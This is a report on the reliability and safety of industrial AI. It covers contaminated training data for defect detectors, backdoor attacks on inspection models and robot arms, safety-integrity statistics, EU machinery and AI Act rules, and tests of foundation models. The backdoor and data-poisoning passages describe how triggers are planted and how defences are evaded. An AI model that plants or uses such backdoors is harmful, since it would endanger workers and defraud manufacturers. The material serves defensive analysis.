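Baitieva and colleagues measured the effect on 15 products from three datasets: Valeo's soldered component (VAD), pills and the VIADUCT products. They replaced 4%, 8% or 16% of the good training images with defective images from the test set and averaged the results over three random selections.

| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, 4% | AUROC, 8% | AUROC, 16% | PG2, clean | PG2, 16% |
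|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 89.2% | 87.3% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 37.0% | 26.8% |
| RD4AD | 87.5% | 85.4% | 85.0% | 84.0% | 33.1% | 30.6% |
| MMR | 86.5% | 84.9% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 32.7% | 27.1% |
| SimpleNet | 80.4% | 76.2% | 72.2% | 68.8% | 25.7% | 14.0% |
| InReaCh | 71.6% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 78.5% | 15.9% | 19.1% |

PatchCore lost only 4.5 points of AUROC at 16%, but its fall in PG2 matters more to a plant. On a line that makes 99,900 good parts a day, that fall would raise the number sent to manual inspection from about 62,900 to 73,100. SimpleNet lost almost 12 points of AUROC on average, and its AUROC on VAD fell to 56.6%, close to guessing.

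InReaCh keeps only patches that recur across many training images, so it can learn from unsorted photographs. It scored higher with contaminated training data than with clean data, but still scored below PatchCore at every level of contamination. Baitieva and colleagues concluded that properly labelled training data remain important.

In one result, however, PatchCore caught more defects when its training data was contaminated. With 2% of good parts rejected, it caught 56.9% of defects after training on clean data and 87.1% at 4% contamination. The team could not explain the increase and called for further investigation.

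### Why SoftPatch+ reports much steeper losses

Wang and colleagues added defective images from the test sets of MVTec AD to its training sets in two ways. In one experiment, they removed those images from the test sets. In the other, they kept the images in the test sets and trained on slightly altered copies, made by rotating the images by up to three degrees, shifting them by up to 3% or adding noise.

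*Real-IAD* (2024) uses a third design, which sets aside the test images first and takes the training defects from the rest. The table shows PatchCore's AUROC under this design at different levels of contamination, as reported in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (Safarov, Park and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Clean | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, added defects removed from the test set | 98.9% | 98.4% | – | – |
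| MVTec AD, added defects also in the test set | 99.1% | 77.8% | 54.3% | 24.2% |
| Real-IAD, separate defects | 91.3% | 90.4% | 89.5% | 88.1% |

When the test set includes the defects added to the training data, the memory bank contains a near-copy of each one, so these defects can score lower than good test parts, which were not used in training. If about a fifth of the test defects scored below every good part and the rest were unaffected, AUROC would fall from 99% to about 78%, as it did at 10% contamination.

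Baitieva and colleagues do not say whether they removed the added defects from the test set, but their small losses suggest that they did. They also used different products from Wang and colleagues, and they replaced good images with defective ones instead of adding defective images to the full set of good ones.

Wang and colleagues consider the harsher test realistic because defects on a production line often look alike. This is plausible for a chipped mould that leaves the same mark on every part, but less so for random scratches. Even two parts from the same chipped mould would usually differ more than a photograph and a slightly rotated copy of it, so the loss in a plant with recurring defects probably lies between the two results.

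### Sensor data

Small amounts of contamination can also severely damage process monitoring. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on normal readings from a water-treatment test site, then contaminated the training data with readings recorded during attacks on the site. These additions were random or followed a simple rule, so a poisoner who optimised them could do more harm.

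Random additions equal to 1% of the normal data cut a nearest-neighbour detector's F1 score from 84.8% to 33.5%. An LSTM autoencoder, which rebuilds sequences of 30 readings, fell from 88.1% to 44.0%. An ordinary autoencoder declined gradually, to about 57% when the additions reached 10%. Principal component analysis, a linear method that compresses the readings into a few weighted sums, started lower at 81.3% but never lost more than 4.5 points. If a plant's records are suspect, this simpler method may work better.

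Part of the steep loss may again come from near-copies shared between the training and test sets. For most detectors, the team split the readings at random, so neighbouring readings from the same attack could end up in both.

### Filtering the training data

SoftPatch+ tries to remove defects before it builds the memory bank. It compares each patch with those at the same position in the other training photographs and discards the most unusual 15%, so it can keep the good patches of a defective part. On MVTec AD with near-copies in the test set, its AUROC was 94.7% at 40% contamination, compared with 24.2% without filtering.

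The benefit is much smaller when the test defects are new. In results listed by Safarov and colleagues, SoftPatch, an earlier version of the filter, beat PatchCore by less than a point on Real-IAD at 40%.

The paper's own method, MeDS, compares each training image with 100 random samples of the training data, each a tenth of the full set. A rare defect has no match in most samples, so it gets a high score, while ordinary patches have a match in nearly all of them. A network learns these scores and then trains further on the images that look most normal. On the Real-IAD dataset at 40% contamination, MeDS raised the AUROC of Dinomaly, a recent detector, from 87.8% to 91.0%. On clean data it slightly lowered Dinomaly's performance, probably because it discarded some useful defect-free images.

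### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes a model give wrong outputs when a chosen trigger appears. The trigger might be a small mark on a part or an object in the camera's view. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test photographs do not contain the trigger, however many there are. An engineer can search for adversarial examples by making small changes to a photograph, but has no similar starting point when searching for a trigger, because its shape, size and position are unknown. If the trigger is something the camera can photograph, an attacker can activate the backdoor in a deployed model without access to the image files.

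Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024) demonstrated this in *BadSAD* on an anomaly detector trained with some labelled anomalies. They assumed that a malicious outside company controlled the whole training process. The test images were small pictures of digits, clothes, animals and vehicles, not factory parts. The table shows averages over tests that each treated a different class of picture as "normal".

| Pictures | AUROC, clean model | AUROC, backdoored model | Anomalies with trigger passed, clean model | Anomalies with trigger passed, backdoored model |
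|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.6% | 96.2% | 0% | 97.1% |
| Clothes | 94.1% | 91.0% | 2.3% | 92.9% |
| Animals and vehicles | 77.4% | 67.5% | 26.6% | 86.7% |

A customer might be suspicious of the ten-point loss on animals and vehicles after comparing the model with a clean one, but customers who outsource training usually don't have a clean model. Adjusting the detection threshold did not help either, because at settings that kept ordinary detection accurate, the model still missed most of the triggered anomalies.

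For comparison, Cheng and colleagues tested an older attack that used wrongly labelled images but did not change the training procedure. It succeeded in 84.8% of cases on digits and 80.1% on clothes, and the attacked model's AUROC was at least as high as the clean model's. An attacker may therefore need to control only the labels.

These results do not carry over directly to PatchCore. Its score depends on the most unusual patch, so making a trigger look normal should not hide a crack elsewhere on the part. An attacker would have to get similar cracks into the memory bank or tamper with the pretrained network.

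### Robot arms trained on altered demonstrations

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors on two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm. A network learned from human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. The tasks were sorting screws by colour and collecting items from a table. The team altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the total, so that the robot would drop an item when an ordinary workshop object was in view.

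| Robot and task | Task completed without trigger | Planted error with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, collecting | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, collecting | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor did not impair the robot's normal work. The high completion rates make this plausible, but the study reports no results for a robot trained on clean demonstrations for comparison.

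Further training on clean demonstrations hardly helped. The planted error still occurred in three or four of five sorting runs, and the robot never completed the task. A second defence removes suspicious background regions from the image before it reaches the network. This reduced the planted error to one run in five, and the robot completed the task in all five. One run therefore seems to count as both an error and a success, which the study does not explain, though the counts may come from separate runs. On a small industrial computer, the robot completed 29 task cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 32 without it.

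The defence assumes that the trigger is in the background, so a trigger on the workpiece could get past it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a similar limitation in many other defences, which look for a compact trigger that is the same every time. These defences can also mistake legitimate but unusual inputs for triggers. This is a particular problem in inspection, where the unusual region may be the defect.

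### Where the risk enters

A company that outsources labelling depends on the contractor's care and honesty. Process data can also become corrupted inside the plant. Ozbek and colleagues list missing labels, misaligned time windows, carelessly merged files and tampering with the database of past readings.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes attacks in which one compromised image network passes its backdoor on to every task that uses it. These attacks targeted general vision models, not factory detectors. But if a plant uses the same downloaded pretrained weights (a network's stored parameters) for all its PatchCore stations, a single tampered file could affect all of them.

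Automatically retraining a model on its own verdicts can contaminate the training data with its mistakes, even without an attacker. An inspector can also contaminate a memory bank that updates immediately by mistakenly marking a correctly rejected part as a false reject.

### Provenance, trusted samples and human review

Provenance records show where each image, label and weight file came from and who changed it. If a contractor turns out to be careless, the plant can find and remove all of that contractor's labels. It can also compare a downloaded file's digital fingerprint with the one the publisher lists, although this doesn't help if the publisher's file contains a backdoor. None of the studies described here tested how well these records work.

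Trusted samples are parts whose labels several people have checked and which the plant never uses for training. The contamination experiments suggest that such samples can reveal damage to a model, since the researchers measured the damage on separate, labelled test data. The samples must include defects, ideally several of each known type, because a detector that can no longer recognise one type may still classify every good part correctly. Trusted samples can't repair a contaminated model. When Ozbek and colleagues reset every threshold using correctly labelled data, the F1 scores still collapsed. Ordinary trusted samples also wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because they lack the trigger.

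Safarov and colleagues tested a way to speed up human review of images before training. They ranked the MVTec AD training images by how suspicious they looked and counted how many a reviewer would have to check to find every defect. At 10% contamination, the reviewer would have to check 12.8% of the images with MeDS and 27.9% with Dinomaly's ordinary scores, or about 38 and 84 images in a set of 300.

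The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every defect and knows when the last one has been found. A real reviewer would have to keep checking for longer to be reasonably sure of having found them all. Checking only whether each label is correct would also miss the training images in *BadSAD*, because the parts carrying the trigger really were normal.

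## When a model's error becomes a safety problem

When a model fails to detect something, the result can be a scratched shaver that passes inspection or a robot that hits a worker. The harm depends on the model's job and on whether anything else in the factory or the product would catch the error in time.

### A scratch, a cracked brake part and a person near a robot

A model that looks for scratches performs a quality function. If it misses one, a customer gets a scratched product and may return it, but nobody gets hurt.

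A model that looks for cracks in brake parts also performs a quality function, but a crack it misses can lead to an injury later. This happens only if the cracked part also passes the factory's remaining tests, goes unnoticed when a garage services the car, and then breaks on the road. Even then, a second brake circuit may stop the car.

These barriers reduce the number of dangerous parts, but more of them get through when escapes rise. The dimmer lamp in the earlier example raised escapes from about two a day to 31. If a load test after the camera catches 90% of the cracked parts that the camera misses, about 0.2 a day leave the factory under the old lamp and about three under the new one. The load test may catch less than 90% of these parts if the camera mostly misses shallow cracks and parts with shallow cracks tend to survive the test.

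A safety function protects people directly. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines it as a function that serves a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. An example is a camera system that stops a robot when somebody comes near. If the system's neural network misses the person, the robot can hit them within a second. Only another protective device, a limit on the robot's speed or force, or the person's own reaction can then prevent an injury.

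The same model error can have very different consequences depending on where the model is used. If a fault-diagnosis model misses a worn bearing in a conveyor, the plant may lose an afternoon's production. If the bearing is in a fan that extracts solvent vapour, its failure could expose workers to the vapour, unless an airflow sensor sounds an alarm first.

False alarms can also create a safety problem. A network that checks ten images a second and wrongly detects a person in 0.01% of them would stop the machine about 86 times a day. Staff might then be tempted to raise the detection threshold or switch the system off. Requiring three images in a row to agree would prevent most false stops, but it would delay a real one by 0.2 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 32 cm.

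### What accident records can show

A documented case of harm requires both an accident and evidence that the model's error caused it. The factory studies described earlier document many errors, but none reports an injury.

Some prominent examples are hypothetical. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes an imaginary forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages and the driver has to brake instead. The example shows how an error could endanger someone, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

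At a meeting of European machinery experts in April 2025, the automation company Pilz described a cyberattack that had severe consequences for the company. The minutes, published as the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), contain a short account of the attack, with no mention of a neural network or an injury.

Even having no documented cases would be weak evidence that these models are safe, because perhaps few machines depend on them. At the same meeting, a representative of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC said that AI-based safety systems did not appear to be used in many machines. Ståhl and Romani write that AI performs a growing number of safety-critical functions, which could also be true if the number is still small.

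Suppose 100 machines use a network to detect people, and each runs for 4,000 hours a year. Together they run for 400,000 hours a year. By the calculation explained below, a year without an accident is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.5 accidents per million hours. At that rate, 10,000 such machines would have about 300 accidents a year.

Investigators may fail to trace an accident to a model. If a brake fails five years after an inspection model passed a cracked part, the accident report will probably list only a brake failure. To connect the failure to the model, investigators would need the original photograph of the part, the score the model gave it and the version of the model in use when the part was inspected.

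The Machinery Regulation requires EU member states to send the Commission data on accidents and serious near misses. The first data were due by 20 July 2025, and more are due every five years. States must also report when a listed category of machinery has had no such events. A reported zero is more informative than a missing entry, but it shows only that nobody has linked such an event to the category. The regulation does not cover cars, so a road accident caused by a cracked brake part would not normally appear in these data.

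### Functional safety and integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) places it in the second of three steps for reducing risk. Designers first try to make the equipment itself safe, for example by using a motor too weak to injure anyone. They then add guards and protective devices for the remaining hazards, and finally tell users about the risks that are left.

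The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A higher level means a lower permitted probability of dangerous failure. For a function needed no more than once a year, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. For one needed more often, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

The last two columns of the table show roughly how much failure-free testing it takes to be 95% confident that a function's failure rate is below the upper limit for its level.

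| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per million hours | Clean demands needed | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 to 10 | 30 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1 to 1 | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 30,000 | 300 million |

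The error rates common in visual inspection would be far too high for most safety functions. PG2, for example, assumes that 2% of defective parts escape. A network that missed 2% of the people approaching a robot would miss someone about every five days if ten people approached each day.

To earn a level, a system must meet both the numerical limit and IEC 61508's requirements for how engineers specify, build and check it. The standard includes these process requirements because testing alone rarely reveals every design error.

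### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose that a network fails with probability *p* on each demand. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Any higher value would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

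*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Showing that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If failures occur at a steady rate λ, the chance of none in *T* hours is exp(−λ*T*), which is 5% when λ is about 3/*T*. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years on one machine running day and night. A hundred machines would need almost three and a half years.

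A network whose true failure probability is 1 in 3,000, a third of the allowed limit, has only a 37% chance of getting through this test's 3,000 trials without a failure. After a single failure, the engineers would need about 4,700 trials in total to show that the failure probability is within the same limit.

The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 3,000 images of one person in 100 seconds, but these amount to little more than one trial because the person wears the same clothes and stands under the same lamp throughout. Bearing researchers made a similar mistake when they treated segments of one recording as separate examples.

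The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 2,970 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in good light and 30 in dim light, the upper bound on the failure rate in dim light is about 10%. If the plant starts a night shift, its failure rate could be far higher than the overall bound. Drift causes the same problem more slowly. Retraining changes the network, so the old trials are no longer direct evidence of how it performs. The bound also doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

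### What the standards provide for AI

A conventional safety program follows a specification. An engineer can write "stop the motor if the door is open" and check that the program does so in every case. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for recognising a person from pixel values, so engineers use a network instead. TR 5469 lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems in verifying AI, along with limited test coverage and drift.

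A relay may wear out at random, and adding a second one helps because both are unlikely to fail at once. But a network that misses people in dark overalls does so every time the conditions recur, and an identical second network would miss them too. Safety engineers call such a repeatable design fault a systematic failure. According to TR 5469, engineers have a robust body of knowledge on avoiding these failures in software without AI, but the available measures need extending for AI.

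The report also notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. It classifies AI by the type of technology and how it affects the system. It describes possible measures, such as mechanisms that detect a problem and switch to another system, supervision functions that keep behaviour within safe limits, and redundancy. As a technical report, it gives guidance rather than requirements that a manufacturer could certify against.

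Its planned successor is a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 covers requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a new project in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft in spring 2026, and its ISO/IEC comment period closed on 11 April.

### A simple safeguard around the network

Factories usually avoid relying on the network for safety. The network can plan a robot's path or slow the robot down when someone seems to be approaching, while a separate, simpler device stops the robot if anything enters a fixed zone. A laser scanner can do this by measuring distances, without recognising a person. In a chemical plant, a relief valve opens at a set pressure whether or not the monitoring model has raised an alarm.

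TR 5469 includes such conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment in its scope, and so does Part 2 of the new specification, as described in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The approach greatly reduces the amount of testing. Suppose the network misses one person in 100 and the scanner one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss the same person once in

100 × 1,000 = 100,000

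approaches. Supporting the network's share takes about 300 clean trials instead of 300,000 for a network working alone. The engineers still have to show that the scanner meets its own limit, but they can draw on established methods for conventional devices.

The calculation is wrong if both devices share a weakness. If dust blinds the camera and the scanner at the same time in one of every 10,000 approaches, the combined failure rate is about 11 in 100,000, which is 11 times the calculated rate. Two networks trained on the same photographs are especially likely to miss the same people. A worker who can press the stop button is an extra safeguard only if they are paying attention and don't assume the network will react.

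The safeguard also has to cover the right hazard. A speed limiter would not have stopped the robot arms described earlier from dropping items when a trigger object was in view, because an arm can drop an item without moving too fast. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to ensure that a machine doesn't drop or eject a piece it is holding, so a robot carrying heavy or sharp parts might need a gripper that stays closed if its control system fails.

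A simple scanner that can't distinguish a person from a pallet stops the robot for both, so a company may want a network to recognise pallets and tell the scanner to ignore them. But if the network mistakes a crouching worker for a pallet, the robot keeps moving. The network therefore performs a safety function, even if the company installed it only to avoid unnecessary stops, and the scanner is no longer an independent safeguard.

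### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. These rules cover some of the attacks described earlier, whether or not the software contains a neural network.

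The regulation adds requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and be correctable at all times. It must also record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. This data could help explain a failure like the one in the forklift story. But the regulation requires it only so that a national authority can check compliance, and gives an injured worker's safety representative no direct right to see it.

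Another rule prohibits changes to a machine's settings or rules, including changes made during its learning phase, if they could lead to a hazard. This makes automatic retraining hard to justify for a safety function, even where it would be acceptable for a station that inspects for scratches.

An independent body must assess six categories of product, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. These categories include safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

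The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and most factory networks have fixed parameters once installed. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that such a network still counts as self-evolving because its behaviour comes from training. That reading would bring more business to companies like Intertek. But the regulation's rules on learning phases and changing parameters seem to fit machines that continue to learn.

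Official guidance may settle the question, but it isn't binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that the Commission had published four chapters of its own guide, including one on corruption and control systems. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved machinery

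The EU also has a general AI law, the AI Act, which sets strict requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. It originally listed machinery in Section A of an annex, so these requirements would have applied directly to AI safety components in machines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved machinery to Section B with effect from 27 July 2026, so only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply to it directly.

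The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The incident reports could fill some gaps in today's accident records.

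### Which models count as safety components?

The Digital Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Recital 7, in the explanatory introduction, excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations".

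Quality control is not excluded altogether, because the definition still includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, even if the component was not meant to protect them. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, products whose AI only assists users or optimises performance avoid the high-risk rules if a failure poses no health or safety risk.

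The definition covers a network that stops a robot to protect a person, but not a model that checks shavers for scratches. The text does not make clear whether it covers a model that checks brake parts for cracks. That model's errors can endanger people, and preventing accidents may be part of its purpose. But the definition covers components of a product or of an AI system, and an inspection camera never becomes part of the car. Ordinary inspection errors may do the most harm in this unclear case.

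### Double regulation or weaker protection?

The main argument for moving machinery is that manufacturers would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component under the AI Act and for the complete machine. In Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, the machine builders' association VDMA calls the earlier arrangement "burdensome double regulation". DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year, though DIGITALEUROPE is an industry association that campaigned for the change.

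Ståhl and Romani reply that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The introduction to the Digital Omnibus supports this, since it lists provisions that let companies build AI checks into their existing risk and quality management. The EU could have tried clearer guidance on those provisions first. KAN, a German occupational safety body, writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

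The unions' second objection is that workers lose protection while the new rules are pending, which industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, calls a major regulatory gap. But the AI Act's high-risk requirements for machinery had not yet begun to apply. According to the law firm Cooley, they were due to apply in August 2027, and the Omnibus also postponed the requirements for AI in other regulated products to August 2028. If the delegated acts are on time and complete, the AI rules for machinery will apply from the same date as those for the other products.

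The requirements could be delayed because the Commission now has to write them first. Under the old arrangement, they would have applied automatically on the set date. Related work has often been late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk AI. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show compliance, but few of these exist yet.

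Ståhl and Romani also warn that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The present definition clearly includes an emergency brake that detects people, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. industriAll Europe points out that negotiators already cut the categories needing independent assessment from 25 to six when they drafted the Machinery Regulation. Both machine-learning categories are among the six, although what they cover depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is unsettled.

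The delegated acts must reflect a list of AI Act provisions that omits Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. One of these duties requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. General EU workplace safety law still requires employers to assess risks and inform staff, but the specific duty for high-risk AI will not carry over to machinery unless lawmakers add it elsewhere.

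The United States puts the main duty on employers instead of manufacturers. A federal workplace rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires employers to protect workers from machine hazards with guards or other devices, whether or not the devices use AI. No general federal rule requires an independent body to assess a machine-learning safety component before its sale, but the EU will require this from January 2027.

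## Whether larger general-purpose models fix these failures

A foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data so that others can reuse it for many tasks. In their 2023 survey of these models in manufacturing, Zhang and colleagues present them as a remedy for the weaknesses of narrow models. Their argument has three premises:

1. Narrow models generalise poorly, are hard to interpret and are open to attack.
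2. They have these faults because they are small and each learns a single task from limited data.
3. A much larger model with broad pretraining overcomes the faults.

The experiments described earlier largely support the claim that narrow models have these faults, but whether small size causes them is less clear. Simpler methods beat neural networks on the simulated Tennessee Eastman faults and on two of the four bearing datasets. Variety in the data seems to matter more, since training on more bearings helped even when the number of samples stayed the same. Some failures also arise outside the model. For example, a model of any size can't detect from a single reading that the thermometer is 3 °C too high.

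### Size, breadth and adaptation

A foundation model can differ from a narrow one in size, breadth of pretraining data and how a plant adapts it to a production line. The plant might write a prompt and attach one photograph of a good part, or retrain the model on thousands of labelled images.

The contrast is one of degree, because many narrow models, including PatchCore, already use a pretrained network.

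The survey's two case studies, both from the Chinese appliance maker Midea, ended with models specialised for one job. In one, the team used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in pictures, to locate components on circuit boards. Without further training, SAM missed some components and outlined others wrongly. After further training on images from the task (fine-tuning), it located components with 97% accuracy, compared with about 80% for traditional methods.

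The other system recognises workers' actions on three production lines. Large foundation models were useful mainly for labelling the training pictures, which cut the cost of annotation by more than 80%. The team then trained a small network to imitate a larger one, so that it could classify an action in under 10 milliseconds, with 96.8% accuracy.

### Bosch's ultrasound images

In *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and Bosch tested several foundation models, without any retraining, on 263 ultrasound images of electronic packages. The scanner sends sound waves into a package under water and turns the echo at each position into a shade of grey. Of the packages, 32 had a crack, a void or separated layers.

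Four of the systems are meant to outline whatever a short text prompt describes, such as "defect". They combine SAM with models that match words to pictures. The table gives their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area both the system and a person outlined, divided by the area either outlined. A perfect match scores 1. The pet photographs were a check that the software worked, with cats in place of defects.

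| Images | Grounding DINO + SAM | SAM + CLIP | CLIP Surgery + SAM | SAA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| MVTec AD | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Bosch ultrasound | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On public data, these four systems did well only on the pet photographs. Even SAA+, which its developers designed to find anomalies, did only moderately well on MVTec AD. Baeuerle and colleagues therefore overstate these systems' public results when they summarise their findings as good performance on public data and failure on Bosch's.

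The fifth model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received each image with a prompt and a picture of a good part, and had to give a verdict and a reason. Its F2 score, which resembles F1 but gives more weight to catching defects, was 0.99 on MVTec AD and 0.37 on the ultrasound images. A program that called all 263 packages defective would have a precision of 32/263, or 0.122, and a recall of 1, so its score would be

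*F*₂ = 5 × 0.122 × 1 / (4 × 0.122 + 1) ≈ 0.41

Gemini therefore did worse than a program that does not use the image. A longer prompt, written with Bosch's process engineers, lowered the score to 0.31.

A narrow classifier built on a pretrained network scored 0.82, so the defects were detectable. The classifier learned from about 210 labelled ultrasound images in each round of testing, while Gemini had one reference image. The comparison shows how much adaptation helps, but not what Gemini could have learned from the same 210 images.

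Baeuerle and colleagues blame the gap between ultrasound images and the pictures the models were trained on, and the scores do fall as the images become less like everyday photographs. The 0.99 may also overstate Gemini's ability. It covers only carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood, and MVTec AD has been public since 2019, so its photographs may have been in Gemini's training data.

### Vision-language models on more products

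Gemini's results on public data were less favourable in a larger test, *MMR-AD* (Yao, Qian and colleagues, April 2026). Vision-language models received a photograph of a good part and one of a part to inspect. They had to decide whether the second part was defective and draw a box around each defect. A box counted as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn box was at least 0.1, which is a lenient threshold.

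| Model | MVTec AD, verdict | MVTec AD, location | VisA, verdict | VisA, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 41.8% | 65.8% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 34.4% | 65.7% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 75.0% | 8.9% | 65.9% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 83.9% | 36.4% | 70.0% | 11.1% |
| Anomaly-R1 (the 7-billion model, fine-tuned) | 88.8% | 66.3% | 74.9% | 36.4% |
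| PatchCore | 93.8% | 73.2% | 83.0% | 44.9% |

The three Qwen rows help separate the effect of size from that of fine-tuning. Making the model ten times larger improved its verdicts on MVTec AD by 8.9 points, while fine-tuning the small version improved them by 13.8 and located far more defects. The fine-tuned model also beat the 72-billion-parameter version on the other two datasets in the comparison. In the InternVL3 family, going from 8 to 38 billion parameters added 5.4 points on MVTec AD and almost nothing on VisA, and lowered the score by 2.4 points on the metal parts of MPDD.

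Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Anomaly-R1 on datasets that were not in the test, so it had learned how to inspect without learning these particular products. PatchCore cannot generalise in this way, but it still did better than Anomaly-R1. It had all the training photographs of defect-free examples of each product. It also had an unfair advantage, because the team chose the threshold that worked best for it on the test images.

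The general models tended to classify good parts as defective. Qwen-QVQ-Max labelled almost every image defective and was still 73.4% accurate on MVTec AD, because most of the test images show defects. GPT-5's accuracy was only five percentage points higher. Its recall of 95.9% and precision of 79.4% imply that, among 100 images of which 73 show defects, it would correctly reject 70 defective parts and wrongly reject about 18 of the 27 good ones. At that rate, a line making 99,900 good parts a day would send about 67,000 of them for rechecking.

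These scores come from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Google has since released Gemini 4, and current models may do much better, so the scores don't show the limits of the approach.

Other teams are trying to broaden the industrial data used for training. *Towards Open-Vocabulary Industrial Defect Understanding with a Large-Scale Multimodal Dataset* (2025) presents about a million defect images with descriptions, and reports competitive results with less than 5% of the usual labelled training data. *Zero-Shot Learning in Industrial Scenarios* (2026) uses more than 80,000 samples from 18 categories, and its method reached an average precision of 42.2% without training on the target task. Broader industrial data therefore seem to reduce the need for labels without yet removing it.

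### SuperADD: a large network with a memory bank

Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, take a different route, combining a large pretrained network with the design of PatchCore. The network, DINOv3, has about 840 million parameters, which stay fixed. The system works as follows:

1. It shrinks each photograph of a good part and multiplies the brightness by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, to imitate changes in lighting.
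2. It cuts the photograph into overlapping windows, reads feature vectors from four layers of the network and stores a varied selection of them in memory banks.
3. It scores an eighth of the good photographs, which it has kept out of the banks. The threshold is the value that 95% of their patch scores fall below, multiplied by a constant of about 1.3 to 1.5.
4. For a new part, it averages each patch's distances to the nearest stored vectors across the four layers, marks the patches above the threshold and closes small gaps in the marked area.

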